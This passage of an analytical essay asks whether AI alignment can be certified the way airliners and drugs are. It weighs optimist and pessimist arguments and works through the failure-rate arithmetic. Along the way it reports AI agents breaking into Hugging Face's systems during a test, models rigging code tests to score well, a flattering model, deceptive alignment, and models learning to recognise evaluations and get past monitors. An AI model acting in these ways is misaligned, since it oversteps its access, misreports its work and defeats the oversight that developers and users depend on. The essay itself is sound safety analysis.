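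He expected alignment to fail for a different reason, which is that developers understand their models too poorly. NASA started with ideas that well-tested science implied would work, and the hard part was putting them into practice. He compares AI developers to alchemists, who had plenty of recipes but didn't know why any of them worked. He writes that an aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like. By that standard, a certifier could refuse to approve an AI system without first proving it dangerous, much as Kelsey did with thalidomide.

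### Why optimists expect more chances

Yann LeCun also compares AI with aviation, but draws the opposite lesson. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet in 1960, put a thousand people in it without testing it and hope it didn't blow up. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. Anybody can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he says, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. On this view, listing ways that AI could go wrong is easier than designing AI that is reliable.

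TIME's editors added a note calling aviation's path to safety a process of trial and error. Even after the worst crash, engineers and regulators are still there to study the wreckage and improve the next design. Yudkowsky thinks AI won't allow this, so LeCun's analogy can't settle the dispute. LeCun also has a different kind of AI in mind. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence and wants to replace them with systems built around explicit objectives, which he thinks can be safe by design. Even if he is right about those systems, that gives little comfort about the ones companies are building now.

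In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations won't let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that misreads its instructions would therefore fail long before it could do much damage.

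This argument works well against careless or over-literal systems. It is weaker against a system that behaves well until it has enough power, behaviour that researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. They say that better AI also helps to detect deception, that developers can look inside a model, and that other defences, such as secure computer networks, don't depend on the model.

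They also assume that people decide how much access a system gets. Nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's systems, yet they broke in during a test. The defenders survived and responded, which fits the optimists' view, but a test was supposed to be the less critical setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements resolved the question. They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk, because nobody has a useful reference class or a precise model to calculate them from. If they are right, pessimists can't justify a high probability of catastrophe, and the good record of airliners and drugs can't justify a low one either.

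Kapoor and Narayanan mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. This aims to make failures less harmful as well as less frequent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up on the misuse of AI, they point to computer worms, which did billions of dollars of damage. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies recovered by improving their software, patching it faster and paying people to report flaws, without governments restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. The example is good evidence that societies can adapt to attacks by people, but no worm threatened to wipe out everyone who might have responded to it.

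*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI resembles past technologies. The effects could be gradual only at first.

### Whether past AI faults were hard to fix

Every AI developer has released models that misbehaved, but one reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's book argued in an online discussion that this record doesn't support the pessimists. Developers had fixed the best-known faults, he said, such as the threatening manner of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Other faults came from commercial incentives, as when OpenAI released a model that flattered its users. And if some models have a fault much less than others, current techniques can probably fix it. On this view, if past performance is the standard, people should worry less about whether alignment is technically possible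 than about laziness and the pursuit of power.

Another participant replied with the example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by rigging the tests that check its code. Companies knew before release that several leading models did this, but couldn't fix it in time, even though customers disliked it. He argued that it might be extremely hard to avoid every fault of this kind before release, though he expected the problem to improve and didn't claim that it was a close analogy for a catastrophe.

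The first reader answered that the case for alignment being hard rests on needing a much higher standard of success than before, and a pessimist could agree. I think that is the right way to read the evidence. Developers made almost all the repairs after the fault had appeared in use, as with the flattering model. Those repairs show that developers can fix visible faults quickly. If one failure would be final, they need to find the fault before release, and their record on that is much worse.

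### Whether weaker systems give useful warnings

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Sam Marks, who had earlier criticised Yudkowsky, accepts that each new level of ability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks researchers can substantially lower that chance by studying how weaker systems go wrong, using them for safety research and strengthening the world's defences before stronger systems arrive. How much this helps depends on the time available and on how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Another commenter calls the dispute quantitative and says that nothing in the essay shows how much will carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones.

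In past certification, a fault in one design has sometimes served as a warning about later ones and sometimes gone unnoticed. Lessons from the Comet's windows carried over to every later airliner. The Therac-20's programming error would have been a valuable warning about the Therac-25, but the older machine's interlocks hid it. Faults in a weak AI system may go unnoticed in a well-isolated test for the same reason, because they cause no harm there.

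Some observations would help to show which outcome is more likely with AI:

| What to watch | If warnings carry over | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a new model | Mostly kinds that its predecessor had, at rates the developer predicted | Kinds that nobody had listed |
| Fixes made on an older model | Still work in later models | Lapse, and developers have to start again |
| Faults that researchers plant on purpose | Auditors find as many in stronger models | Auditors find fewer as models improve |
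| Behaviour when the model has more access | Matches its behaviour in tests | Changes when the model could get away with more |

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, which suggests that some of the developers' methods carry over. But OpenAI also says that each generation gets better at recognising evaluations, so older tests are becoming less useful as warnings. Developers could make the next comparison more informative by publishing their predictions before testing a model. Otherwise, people can treat any fault the developers catch as a sign that the checks work or that alignment is failing, depending on what they already believed.

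A warning also helps only if it reaches people who can use it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported because the European duty to report has important limits. It cites two other incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and the other an Australian government health portal. Both happened before the Hugging Face attack but became known only after it.

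### How low the rate would have to be

Suppose developers make 20 declarations that systems powerful enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe are aligned, and people will tolerate a total chance of 1 in 10,000 that any of these declarations leads to a catastrophe. Because the chances add up, each declaration can have at most about a 5 in a million chance of leading to one.

By the rule of three, showing from a record alone that the failure rate is below the limit of 0.000005 per certificate would take about 600,000 comparable certificates (3 / 0.000005) without a failure. Lexchin studied only 528 drugs, and 4.2% of them were withdrawn, a rate more than 8,000 times the limit. Even if none had been withdrawn, the record would still have been compatible with a failure rate of 0.57%. That is over 1,100 times the limit and would mean about an 11% chance of at least one failure among 20 certificates.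 At the pace Canada approved those drugs, 600,000 approvals would take over 22,000 years.

US medical devices cleared by equivalence are a much larger class, with 28,246 certificates in ten years. Even if none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been about 21 times too high.

The result depends heavily on how much risk people will accept:

| Tolerated chance of catastrophe over 20 declarations | Limit for each declaration | Clean certificates needed |
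|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 in a million | 600,000 |

Even the strictest row isn't especially cautious. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, about 2,000 times as many as airline accidents caused in 2025. The number of declarations is also a guess. It could be higher than 20 because, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out, advanced AI systems may build their own successors, and each of those would have to be safe too. Fewer certificates would be needed if all 20 declarations relied on one assumption and could fail only together. Each declaration could then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and 30,000 clean certificates would be enough.

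The comparison with drugs is unfair in one important way, because a drug's withdrawal means that its approval was a false assurance, not that it caused a catastrophe. The chance that a declaration leads to catastrophe is the chance that it is false multiplied by the chance that a false one ends in catastrophe. If only one false declaration in 1,000 ended in catastrophe, up to 0.5% of declarations could be false without the overall risk exceeding 1 in 200,000, and 600 certificates with no failures would be enough to show a rate that low. A class the size of Lexchin's would be almost large enough if nothing in it had failed. At his actual rate of 4.2%, staying within the same limit would require that no more than about one false declaration in 8,300 end in catastrophe.

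Much of the disagreement is about this second factor. Narayanan and Kapoor think that gradual adoption and strong defences would keep the factor small by stopping most failures early. Yudkowsky thinks that it would be close to one for a superintelligence. Past certificates cannot measure the factor, because no certified product has ever been able to end certification itself.

A more basic problem with counting is that the rule of three assumes someone would have seen any failure. If a catastrophe would leave no one to record it, anyone who checks the record will find no catastrophe, whatever the true rate. The first argument that the collider was safe overlooked this problem. People can still count smaller failures and near misses, which is one reason reporting them matters.

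So a rate of 5 in a million would have to come from an argument about the system and its safeguards, as it does for a type certificate. A higher risk before any checks requires a stronger argument. If one in ten new systems would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the checks and safeguards together must stop all but one in 20,000 of those catastrophes. If warnings from weaker systems let developers remove 90% of the dangerous faults, the other safeguards would still have to stop all but one in 2,000 of the rest. Someone who puts the starting risk at one in a million would conclude that new systems meet the limit without any checks.
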